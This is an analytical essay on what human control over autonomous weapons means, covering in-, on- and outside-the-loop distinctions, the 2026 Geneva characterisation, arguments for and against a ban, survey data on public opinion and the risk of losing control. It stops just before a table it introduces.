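# Human control requirements for autonomous weapons, and who the humans in control are

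## What it means for a person to be in, on or outside the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recounts that one kind, radar-guided guns that shoot down missiles and aircraft, has been in service since the early 1980s, mostly where there are few civilians. Machine learning and better sensors now make it possible to build autonomous weapons for more kinds of target in more crowded places. Many governments and campaigners have responded by demanding that a person stay "in the loop" or "on the loop" whenever a weapon attacks.

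It is hard to turn the demand for human control into a clause, or to decide whether a particular weapon satisfies one, because an attack is a series of separate acts. A person can take part in some and not in others, and the phrase "in the loop" does not specify which ones count.

### The steps of an attack

NATO's procedure for planned strikes shows how long the chain can be. As Sari describes it, the alliance's political council first settles which sets of targets the staff may consider. Analysts then find and describe candidates and put them on a list. Other staff check the quality of the intelligence and whether each candidate is a lawful military objective that the rules of engagement allow forces to strike. Commanders rank the remaining candidates, approve some and pass those down to the units that will carry out the attack. Just before firing, the unit must confirm that the object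 in front of it is the approved target. Unexpected targets are judged by the same criteria, but in a shorter and less formal sequence.

Six steps describe an attack in enough detail for drafting a rule. A person or a machine must find an object, identify it, select it from the candidates, decide that the attack may go ahead, engage the object and assess the result. A person can act at every step. They can watch the sensor feed, check the identification against other intelligence, choose the target, approve or refuse the attack, call it off while it is under way, and look at the damage before anyone strikes again. People also act before the first step, when they write the target profile, which is the sensor pattern that will cause an autonomous weapon to attack, and when they activate the weapon.

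The decision step matters most legally because it is when the attacker applies international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians.

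### Three positions for the person

A person is in the loop when they must approve each attack before it happens. The usual example is a remotely piloted drone. The aircraft may fly itself for hours, but its crew watch the video, pick the target and release the weapon.

A person is on the loop when the weapon attacks by itself while they watch and can stop it. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that many navies mount on ships as a last defence against missiles, works this way in its automatic mode. The crew switch it on and can switch it off. The US Navy says the gun performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and "kill assessment", in a description quoted by Saxon (2016) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*.

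A person is outside the loop when, after a weapon is activated, nobody approves its attacks or can stop them. The usual example is Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a small aircraft that circles over an area and is itself the warhead). *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a summary of Sari's argument for the Lieber Institute's blog at West Point, describes how it works. A crew can launch Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, Harpy breaks off. People decided beforehand that active enemy radars were military objectives, compiled the library and set how close a match must be, but nobody chooses the particular radar it hits.

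| Step | Remotely piloted drone (in the loop) | Phalanx in automatic mode (on the loop) | Harpy in loitering mode (outside the loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew, using the drone's sensors | Gun's radar | Munition's radar seeker |
| Identify | Crew and analysts | Gun, by preset criteria | Munition, by its signal library |
| Select | Crew or commander | Gun | Munition |
| Decide | Crew or commander, for each attack | Crew, by switching to automatic mode | Crew, by launching |
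| Engage | Crew fire | Gun fires; crew can stop it | Munition dives; nobody is placed to stop it |
| Assess | Crew watch the result | Gun, then crew | People, later, by other means |

These categories describe a person's position rather than a permanent property of a machine, so the same weapon can be classified differently. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) places Phalanx outside the loop because a person's capacity to monitor and react is so much poorer than the machine's. The entry's test is whether the crew could stop the gun in time, which a rule requiring only an off switch would not address. Makers' statements are not a reliable guide either. Israel Aerospace Industries told Saxon in 2015 that there was "always a man-in-the-loop" when its weapons acquired targets and that no current system had a loitering mode. But its promotional material for Harpy described a weapon that loitered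 for many hours, detecting and attacking radars autonomously.

### Where the terms come from, and what they leave open

The three terms were already in use when *Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, made them the common language of the debate. The report sorted robotic weapons into those that use force only on a human command (in the loop), those that select and attack targets while supervised by an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that do so with no human input (outside the loop). It also counted a weapon on the loop as "fully autonomous" if supervision was so limited that the person was in effect outside the loop, an earlier form of the argument over Phalanx.

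In the same month the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that it revised in 2023. The directive makes similar distinctions but does not refer to loops. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, the system can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator, even when an operator is supervising it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card made with the British defence ministry's research laboratory, the Pentagon's strategy and policy mention a human in the loop only in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, on decisions to use nuclear weapons.

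The card's main criticism is that people who use the phrase seldom specify which loop they mean. Its example is AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991. AMRAAM is a "fire-and-forget" weapon, meaning that it can finish the attack without the pilot after launch. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of air, turns on its own radar, picks up the target and works out how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but outside it if the loop is the final search and homing.

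The AMRAAM pilot chose one particular aircraft, whereas the Harpy crew chose a kind of radar and a place to look for it. Thephrase "fire and forget" does not capture this difference, since Harpy's maker has used it for Harpy too.

### The characterisation agreed in Geneva

States have been working on that same line in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which drafts text on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Paragraph 25 of this non-binding text characterises the weapons that the rest of it covers.

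The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the December 2025 draft, already contained the core of the wording. A lethal autonomous weapon system combines one or more weapons with technological components and can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in carrying out those tasks. It still counts if its users employ it only to injure people or to destroy objects. The definition depends on what the system does, so the system can have any shape and need not contain artificial intelligence.

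Under one subparagraph, an operator who sets the parameters of the target beforehand does not thereby take the weapon out of the characterisation. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the GGE's Chair added this when he brought the verb "identify" back into the draft and some delegations feared that it would narrow the scope. Without the subparagraph, for example, a government could argue that Harpy does not identify targets by itself, and so falls outside any rule, because the people who load its signal library have done part of the identifying.

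Shortly before adoption, the Chair read two further understandings into the record, which are preserved in an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose or main function. On that reading, a gun with an automatic mode remains a lethal autonomous weapon system even when its crew approve every burst, and having someone on the loop does not take a weapon out of the definition either.

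He also distinguished between a specific group of targets and a category. A weapon can fall outside the characterisation if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation, but it stays inside if they give it a category within which it determines what to attack. This distinction is likely to be hard to draft, because formations move, split up and mix with other traffic, and a weapon sent against one column of trucks may still have to identify which trucks belong to it.

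AMRAAM falls fairly clearly outside this characterisation when it is fired at an aircraft the pilot has chosen, because it is then engaging a preselected target. It is likewise semi-autonomous under the US directive. But the characterisation depends on what a weapon is capable of, so the case for excluding such a missile would be much weaker if a crew could also fire it into empty sky to home on whatever its radar detected first.

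In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the July draft of paragraph 25 "a workable and principled definition" and urged states not to weaken it. After the text was adopted, Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said that states had substantially diluted it in the last hours, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The ICRC was judging an earlier version, so the two assessments do not contradict each other.

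A US Senate bill, S.4697, covers a weapon that can identify, select *or* engage targets without further intervention, where the GGE's definition uses "and". Read literally, the bill covers AMRAAM, which engages by itself, and a drone that labels vehicles automatically while its crew make every decision to fire. Sari thinks the dispute over verbs is misplaced, because people and machines share both identification and selection even in the most autonomous weapon. He wants drafters to ask which tasks people complete before activation and which the machine performs afterwards. That question is more useful for assessing an actual weapon, and the six steps are one way to ask it.

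### Two terms to handle with care

The term "semi-autonomous" is best kept out of a rule because sources define it differently. Under the US directive it describes a weapon that attacks only what an operator has selected, and Saxon's examples include cruise missiles that fly great distances to targets approved before launch. The British training card uses the word for systems in the loop, which need human input at every stage, while *Warfare* uses it for systems on the loop. Press reports use it even more loosely. For example, bdnews24 (2026) wrote of "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza without saying what the people did. A rule that permitted only semi-autonomous weapons would therefore allow Phalanx under one definition and forbid it under another.

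The other confusion is between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for the people who order the attack. Sari gives three examples. The Pentagon's Project Maven detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks sources, for instance to see whether a flagged telephone is at a given address, and suggests targets to analysts. Lattice, made by the American company Anduril, merges data from many sensors into one picture. None of these systems applies force, and a human must make at least one decision before their output leads to an attack. They are therefore not autonomous weapons, and a rule limited to autonomous weapons does not cover them.

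Yet both kinds of system raise the same doubt about the person's role. Sari notes that automation can reduce an operator's part to confirming what the software has already produced. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this worse. An analyst who approves a long list of suggested targets is in the loop by any definition given here. A rule meant to protect the quality of human decisions, and not just to require that a human makes them, has to cover both kinds of system.

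### Who checks the target, and when

The duty of precaution shows why the person's position matters in law. Sari divides target verification into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that this particular object is the one about to be hit. A drone crew can finish all four before firing, but a Harpy crew cannot, because it doesn't know which emitter the munition will find, even though it knows that hostile radars are lawful targets. In Sari's example, everyone may agree that rocket launchers are military objectives, but the object the sensor has detected may still be an ice-cream van.

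According to the Lieber Institute piece, the ICRC holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, so they must do so when they activate the weapon. At that moment, users must satisfy themselves that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it operates. Sari objects that nobody can verify an object that no one has yet found. He argues that the ICRC's position, taken strictly, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

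He is right that in these weapons the machine makes the final confirmation, after activation. But the person's earlier judgement can still be meaningful. Launching Harpy over open sea, where the only radars belong to enemy warships, is different from launching it over a city, and the crew can know that difference beforehand. Proportionality is harder to judge in advance because it depends on who happens to be near the target when the weapon strikes. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which gives up the speed that was the reason for using it. It can make the assessment itself, which is widely agreed to be beyond current systems. Or its makers can program it to break off whenever it detects that civilians or civilian property might be harmed, which is the least technically demanding option but would make the weapon unusable in many of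 the places where armies now fight.

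## Deciding what a ban should prevent

Launching Harpy over a city is harder to justify than launching it over open sea, but whether that warrants a ban depends on the harm the drafters want to prevent. Campaigners give five main reasons for banning weapons with people outside the loop, and these do not all support the same ban. They argue that machines cannot make the legal judgements an attack requires, that nobody can be held responsible for the results, that killing by machine violates human dignity, that such weapons make war easier to start, and that they make mass killing cheap. The fear of losing control of the weapons is a separate matter, because it depends on how often they fail.

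Two weapons help to show why. One is a Phalanx-type ship's gun in automatic mode, facing missiles that arrive too fast for the crew to stop any particular burst, so in practice the crew are outside the loop. The other is a hypothetical small drone that hunts people. Its users launch it over a district with a target profile of a human outline, body heat and perhaps the shape of a rifle. It searches for an hour and dives on the first match, and nobody sees the victim before it strikes.

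### Judging surrender, injury and disproportionate harm

The first premise of the legal argument for a ban is that attacks must comply with distinction and proportionality and must spare enemies who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. The second is that a match between a sensor reading and a stored pattern does not show whether an attack complies with any of these rules. Proponents conclude that, because nobody looks again after activation, an autonomous weapon will attack people whom no one has judged to be lawful targets, and that states should therefore prohibit it. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that distinction, proportionality and military necessity already implicitly require human judgement, and he wants a treaty to make that requirement explicit.

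On a drone's thermal camera, a sniper lying still in a ditch looks much like a man bleeding to death there. Software can learn to detect raised hands, and a current vision model may do it well on clear video. But soldiers also surrender by climbing out of a vehicle, dropping a rifle or waving a shirt, and an enemy who knows which gesture stops the drone can fake it. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because the military advantage of killing a particular soldier at a particular moment depends on the commander's plan, which can't be determined from camera footage.

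Machines also fail in ways that people do not. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) cites tests in which researchers searched for inputs that would fool vision systems, and got them to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Those systems are now old, but even a weapon that outperformed soldiers on average could still make a disastrous mistake that any person on the spot would have avoided.

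Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that the early campaigners confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of weapons. A weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody could direct it at a lawful target or limit its effects. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may still be lawful in a desert or on the high seas, where it will meet no civilians, and a commander who launches it into a crowded town breaks existing law. Russia and the United States have similarly argued in Geneva that existing international humanitarian law applies in full to these weapons and that no new treaty is needed to restrain them.

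This is a good answer about civilians, but it works less well for surrender, because a soldier can give up in a desert too. Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. Defenders of the drone can point out that a gunner who shells a trench may lawfully kill someone who was about to put his hands up. But the gunner cannot see into the trench, whereas the drone's users have chosen a weapon that leaves nobody able to look, even though its camera is pointed at the man from a few metres away.

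Little of this applies to the gun. A missile in flight cannot surrender, and its legal status does not change between detection and interception, so the crew can judge missiles as a class before switching to automatic mode. They still have to consider what else the radar might detect, such as an airliner or a friendly aircraft, and where the gun's shells will land. Those are reasons to restrict when and where a crew may use the mode, but poor reasons to ban it.

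### Who answers for an unlawful killing

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. In his example, the aircraft knows that the soldiers are surrendering and, without malfunctioning, kills them for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

1. A just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
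2. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, neither the programmers, nor the commander, nor the machine can fairly answer for the people it kills.
3. It is therefore unethical to use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy, because the relatives of an enemy who is killed have a claim to know who did it and why. He adds that courts cannot deter war crimes without someone to prosecute.

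To support the second premise, Sparrow considers each candidate for blame in turn. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon can attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, it will make choices the programmers could neither predict nor control. The commander accepts a risk by launching the weapon, but the more freely it chooses, the less the commander controls it. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that moves people as human suffering does, and Sparrow doubts that any machine will. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but cannot bear the blame themselves.

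Most critics attack the second premise. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, contends that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption and that these weapons are not wrong in principle. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the philosopher Susanne Burri holds that a conscientious commander deploys the weapon only where it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible, and that a commander who deploys it anywhere else is to blame. Schmitt likewise holds the person who launches the weapon responsible. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors who oppose a ban, argued in *Law and ethics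 for robot soldiers* (2012) that individual criminal guilt is only one kind of accountability, and that states can also answer for what their weapons do.

The strength of these replies depends on what the commander could foresee. Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, defines a commander as controlling an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without that order. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that commanders must then know that the real battlefield is similar to the one they expect. The current Harpy can search for up to nine hours. In that time an enemy may move a radar from empty ground to a school yard, and an order that was safe at launch would no longer give the commander control over the outcome.

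Courts face a further obstacle because a conviction for a war crime requires intent or knowledge. The commander, the software engineers and the officials who reviewed the weapon may all truthfully say they did not foresee the attack. A blank check identifies someone to hold responsible but does not establish that the person had the required intent or knowledge. Compensation from the state repairs some of the damage, but Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that it does not replace a criminal conviction, which declares that a person did wrong.

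The deeper gap in responsibility that Sparrow described doesn't apply to the gun or the drone, since neither has reasons of its own. A practical gap remains, and it widens with the time and disorder between the order and the strike. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense of being somewhat unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who fires is responsible for the risk. If the gun hits an airliner, investigators can ask who switched it to automatic mode and who was supposed to know what was in the sky. A commander whose drone has searched a populated district for an hour can more plausibly plead ignorance. Shorter search times and a named responsible officer would narrow the practical gap without a ban.

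Requiring a person to approve every attack would not completely close the responsibility gap, because decision-support systems can also create one. Sparrow notes that the same question about blame arises when a fighter pilot destroys an aircraft because software wrongly marked it as hostile.

### Human dignity

Many opponents would object even if the drone killed only combatants who were still fighting and a court could always find someone to hold responsible. They hold that taking a life is permissible only if someone able to understand its value has decided to take it. Since a machine can't understand that value, they believe killing by machine wrongs even a lawful target. Asaro argues that the rights to life and due process imply a duty not to authorize a machine to start using lethal force unless a human has determined, in each case, that the force is legitimate. He would apply the same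 rule to police and border guards.

Christof Heyns made the idea prominent at the United Nations in 2013, when he was its special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. In a report to the Human Rights Council, he argued that a person should make the decision to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each life lost. He asked states to suspend the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on a framework for them. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) argues that combatants owe it even to their enemies to treat them as persons, and that nobody relates in this way to a soldier whom a machine has selected as a target.

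A reply with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the difference between these weapons and accepted ones illusory. Artillery crews and bomber pilots legally kill people they have never seen, let alone considered as individuals. Burri argues that a robot following its algorithms shows no more disrespect than a lion does to its prey. The lion comparison is weak because the complaint is against the people who release the robot. The artillery comparison is much harder to answer. Advocates of a ban can say that gunners at least decide to strike a particular position at a particular moment, whereas the drone's users let a sensor determine which person dies. Informed people disagree about how much that matters morally, and field tests won't resolve the question. The idea of dignity is also contested, and Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*,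 lists both critics and supporters of its use against these weapons.

The dignity argument is useful for drafting because its scope is clear. It applies wherever a machine selects people to kill, so it applies to the drone but not to the defensive gun, as long as the gun fires only at missiles. If the same gun automatically shoots down a crewed aircraft, the pilot dies without anyone having decided on that death, and the objection applies to the gun too. A rule that exempts defensive guns on grounds of dignity should therefore specify what they may shoot at.

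### Easier wars

Leaders who start a war put their own soldiers at risk and suffer politically when those soldiers die. Autonomous weapons take soldiers out of danger and so weaken this restraint on going to war. One argument for a ban is that leaders who have these weapons will fight more readily, so states should give them up to preserve the restraint. Asaro adds that the danger shifts from combatants to civilians.

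Anderson and Waxman reply that this reasoning would count against almost anything that keeps soldiers safe. They add that it treats people in the war zone as hostages, exposing them to more harm than necessary so that politicians will hesitate.

The reply doesn't refute the prediction that safer wars will be more frequent, which may well be true. But the argument gives little support to a rule requiring a human in the loop. A drone crew on another continent approves every strike and runs no physical risk, so requiring human approval would barely change how politically difficult it is to go to war. Part of the argument does depend on autonomy, because trained crews are scarce and a government that must staff every drone can sustain only so many attacks. The gun could make conflict more or less likely. A well-defended fleet may sail into a confrontation that it would otherwise avoid, or its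 captain may feel able to absorb an attack without firing back.

### Cheap mass killing

Requiring human approval also limits massacres. If ten thousand drones need ten thousand approvals, whoever plans the killing needs many accomplices, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. Without the approvals, the main limit is the number of drones the killer can afford. Supporters of a ban argue that this number is rising, that states and armed groups will both exploit it, and that the weapons must not become common. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2019) warned that falling prices and easier technology were starting an arms race that would be hard to stop. Ethik und Militär's *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons* (2014) also lists proliferation among the reasons to act early.

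The main reply is that a treaty would disarm law-abiding states and leave others armed. Armed groups do not sign treaties, and states could cheat because the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software update that no inspector can see. Anderson and Waxman thought a ban was impractical partly because autonomy is added in small steps. Law-abiding states would also feel pressure to defect. Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, still expects weapons that wait for a human decision to lose to those that do not, because battles are speeding up and enemies can jam the link to the operator. In a discouraging recent precedent, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, have left the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

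A ban could still limit arsenals large enough for mass killing, because these usually need factories, suppliers and buyers, all of which states can regulate. Armed groups also capture, steal or receive weapons that states have made. A ban would not stop a workshop from converting a few drones, so it would do more to limit the number of weapons in the world than to prevent their first use. Of the five arguments, this one depends most directly on having nobody in the loop, and it does not apply to a heavy gun fixed to a ship.

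Opponents also used to object that a ban was premature. Reason's *Killer Robots*, an American opinion piece, made this argument during the early Geneva meetings, and Human Rights Watch (2014) itself wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. In a joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published in November 2026, Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn spoke of growing reports that militaries were testing, integrating and deploying such weapons. The objection is much weaker now. The danger is that armies will come to depend on the weapons before negotiators agree on a ban.

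### What "public conscience" can bear

Advocates also say that the public finds these weapons repugnant, and they cite the Martens clause to give the claim legal weight. The clause first appeared in a Hague convention of 1899 and appears again in the First Additional Protocol. Under it, where no treaty covers a case, people remain protected by principles derived from custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

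Lawyers disagree about the legal force of those words. On the narrowest reading, they mean only that custom still binds states where no treaty applies. Others use the clause to interpret unclear rules in favour of the people at risk. On the broadest reading, public conscience is a source of law that can by itself make a weapon illegal. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice praised the clause as a way of dealing with new military technology, but it did not declare nuclear weapons illegal on the basis of public opinion.

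*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) gives some idea of what the public thinks. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, through Ipsos online panels between 28 January and 2 March 2026. They registered their hypotheses beforehand and set quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Respondents also said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

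| Country | AI suggests attack options during combat | Defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
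| Italy | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

All figures are means on scales from 1 to 7, whose midpoint is 4 (the paper mistakenly gives 3.5). In every country, the system that kills without human intervention was the least popular of the six uses, but its average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. The same people agreed, mostly by wide margins, that machines should never do what this system appears to do, so supporters and opponents of a ban could both quote the survey accurately.

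The statistical analysis suggests that the moral objection mainly affects support for the fully autonomous system. Jungherr and colleagues combined three questions into a measure of principled opposition to lethal autonomy. This measure barely predicted support for the six uses taken together (a standardised coefficient of −0.02), but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system (−0.17). The belief that AI benefits society predicted support for that system much more strongly (0.74).

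The survey's wording limits what a drafter can conclude from these numbers. Respondents may have pictured something like the gun when they read "defence system", and "enemy units" could mean launchers, tanks or a platoon of conscripts. The survey therefore cannot show how they would rate a drone that hunts people, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive example would bring out more of the principled opposition. The averages may also be somewhat too favourable, because people with stronger principled opposition were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. In France 28.5 per cent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six, against 6.6 per cent in China. The sample covers only internet users and does not include Ukraine, Russia, Israel or any country in Africa or Latin America.

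This evidence is too mixed to show that public conscience already forbids autonomous weapons, even under the ambitious reading of the Martens clause. It modestly supports interpreting doubtful rules in favour of human control over killing. A government can also cite it as a reason to legislate without relying on any reading of the clause.

### Why the line falls at weapons that target people

The arguments bear very unequally on the two weapons.

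| Argument | Gun that shoots down missiles | Drone that hunts people |
|---|---|---|
| Legal judgement | Limited: the crew can judge missiles as a class beforehand, but must keep other aircraft safe | Strong: surrender, injury and civilian status depend on what a person is doing at that moment |
| Responsibility gap | Small: the threat is known and the engagement lasts seconds | Larger: a long search among people makes ignorance a plausible defence |
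| Human dignity | None, unless the target has people on board | Strong for those who accept the premise |
| Easier wars | Uncertain | Some, though a piloted drone has much the same effect |
| Cheap mass killing | None | Strong |

An outright ban is easiest to defend where the machine's target is a person. An emitting radar or an approaching missile has a signature closely tied to its military function, but a human body does not. A man looks much the same to a heat sensor whether he is fighting, wounded or held prisoner. Restricting a drone to a smaller area or a shorter flight reduces the number of mistakes, but it does not remove this difficulty or answer the dignity objection.

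Many advocates have come to favour prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. Human Rights Watch argued in its early papers for a ban on developing, producing and using all fully autonomous weapons. In November 2026 it joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for a protocol that would make this division, which the Red Cross also proposes. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain why a single rule for all autonomous weapons would not work. A rule against all autonomy would abolish Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which defend against missiles and shells and whose use no one has seriously contested in international forums. A rule that kept these systems by exempting all autonomous weapons would also permit Harpy.

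Restricting an autonomous weapon to targeting objects does not sufficiently protect people. The Harpy attacks radars, but a radar may have a crew inside and a school next door. Even if drafters exempt the Harpy from the ban, they should limit where and when it can be used.

The strongest opposing argument concerns places civilians do not enter. South Korea has developed a robotic sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, for its border with the North. Its defenders could say that anyone walking through a closed military zone at night is a legitimate target, but that person may be a defector. A commander using such a gun can keep its sensors automatic and require a person to approve the shot, which adds little difficulty at a fixed post with a reliable cable.

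A manufacturer could try to evade a ban on targeting people by claiming that its drone attacks rifles, radios or helmets, and that the person holding or wearing them is incidental. The ban should therefore cover any target profile that detects people directly or through things they carry or wear. Drafters would still have to decide whether to cover weapons that attack crewed vehicles. A tank is easier to recognise than a soldier, and its crew can abandon it, but a weapon that attacks tanks automatically will kill people whom nobody has individually chosen. Someone who supports the ban mainly on grounds of dignity will want it to include such weapons, while someone concerned with surrender and mistaken identity can accept strict limits on them instead.

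## Estimating the risk of losing control

Users lose control of a weapon when it makes attacks they did not intend and they cannot stop it in time. People who reject every argument about dignity or responsibility can still worry about this, because such a weapon endangers its own side as well as civilians. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) makes the case for this concern in detail. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that the weapon works well and lawfully under most conditions and asks how much damage it could do when it does not.

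The feared disaster has four stages:

1. The weapon meets a situation its makers did not foresee, or an enemy deceives it.
2. It attacks something its users did not want it to attack.
3. Other weapons with the same software make the same mistake.
4. Nobody stops them until they have done a great deal of harm.

Complicated software often meets situations its makers did not foresee. Scharre recounts that when eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, a fault that testing had missed. Rigorous testing has in some cases cut errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a program of 20 million lines, roughly the size of the F-35 fighter's, would still contain at least 2,000 errors, though most would probably be harmless. Enemies can also send a sensor false signals, break into the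 software, or study what makes the weapon fire and then trigger it.

Mistaken attacks are familiar in war, but autonomous weapons add a new risk because identical weapons can all make the same mistake, just as eight identical aircraft once failed together. Soldiers make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same one. A false intelligence report can mislead many crews, although some of them will probably doubt it.

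How far the harm spreads depends on how quickly someone can intervene. Scharre compares weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor. HARM, an American missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. If it hits the wrong thing, the crew can decide not to fire another. A Harpy with the same fault can search for hours and find a wrong target, and its crew may be unable to recall it, but it can destroy only one target. A reusable drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval to fire could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

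### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

Scharre's argument draws on *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are tightly coupled and whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully map. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to the next before people can understand it and step in. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

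The standard example is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve on their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the stuck one.

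Those operators were trained and at their controls, which should worry anyone drafting a rule that relies on a supervisor. A sailor watching a gun in automatic mode may be within reach of the off switch but not realise in time that a radar track is false. The sailor has one advantage, because a gun that stops firing is usually safe, whereas a reactor core stays hot after it shuts down. The sailor therefore only has to notice that something is wrong, not work out what it is. This advantage disappears if real missiles are also approaching, because switching off the gun then exposes the ship.

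Requiring approval before each attack loosens the coupling, since one mistake cannot lead straight to the next. Perrow's theory gives no estimate of how likely an accident is, and it is hard to disprove. Any accident seems to confirm it, and a long period without one can always be explained by saying that the accident has yet to come. The theory still gives drafters a good reason to limit the damage from a failure as well as try to prevent it.

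### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and describe no real weapon. An army launches 100 identical weapons, and each makes two attacks an hour. Normally one attack in a hundred hits the wrong target. The errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one weapon does not make a mistake by another more likely. The expected number of wrong attacks is:

weapons × attacks per hour × error rate × hours

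In one hour that comes to 100 × 2 × 0.01 × 1, or 2 wrong attacks.

The enemy then finds a signal that makes half of all attacks go wrong, and it works on every weapon. The formula now gives 100 × 2 × 0.5 × 1, or 100 wrong attacks an hour. If a supervisor notices and stops all the weapons after 30 minutes, they will have made about 50 wrong attacks, compared with one in an ordinary half hour.

An average error rate can hide this danger. Suppose the shared fault appears in one of every hundred half-hour operations. Over those hundred operations, the weapons make 10,000 attacks, of which about 149 are wrong. The average error rate rises only from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. A buyer who saw only that figure might think the fault unimportant, although a third of the wrong attacks happened in a single half hour.

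Limits set in advance cap the harm even when nobody is watching. The table shows the effect of several limits after the shared fault appears, assuming the weapons still make two attacks an hour.

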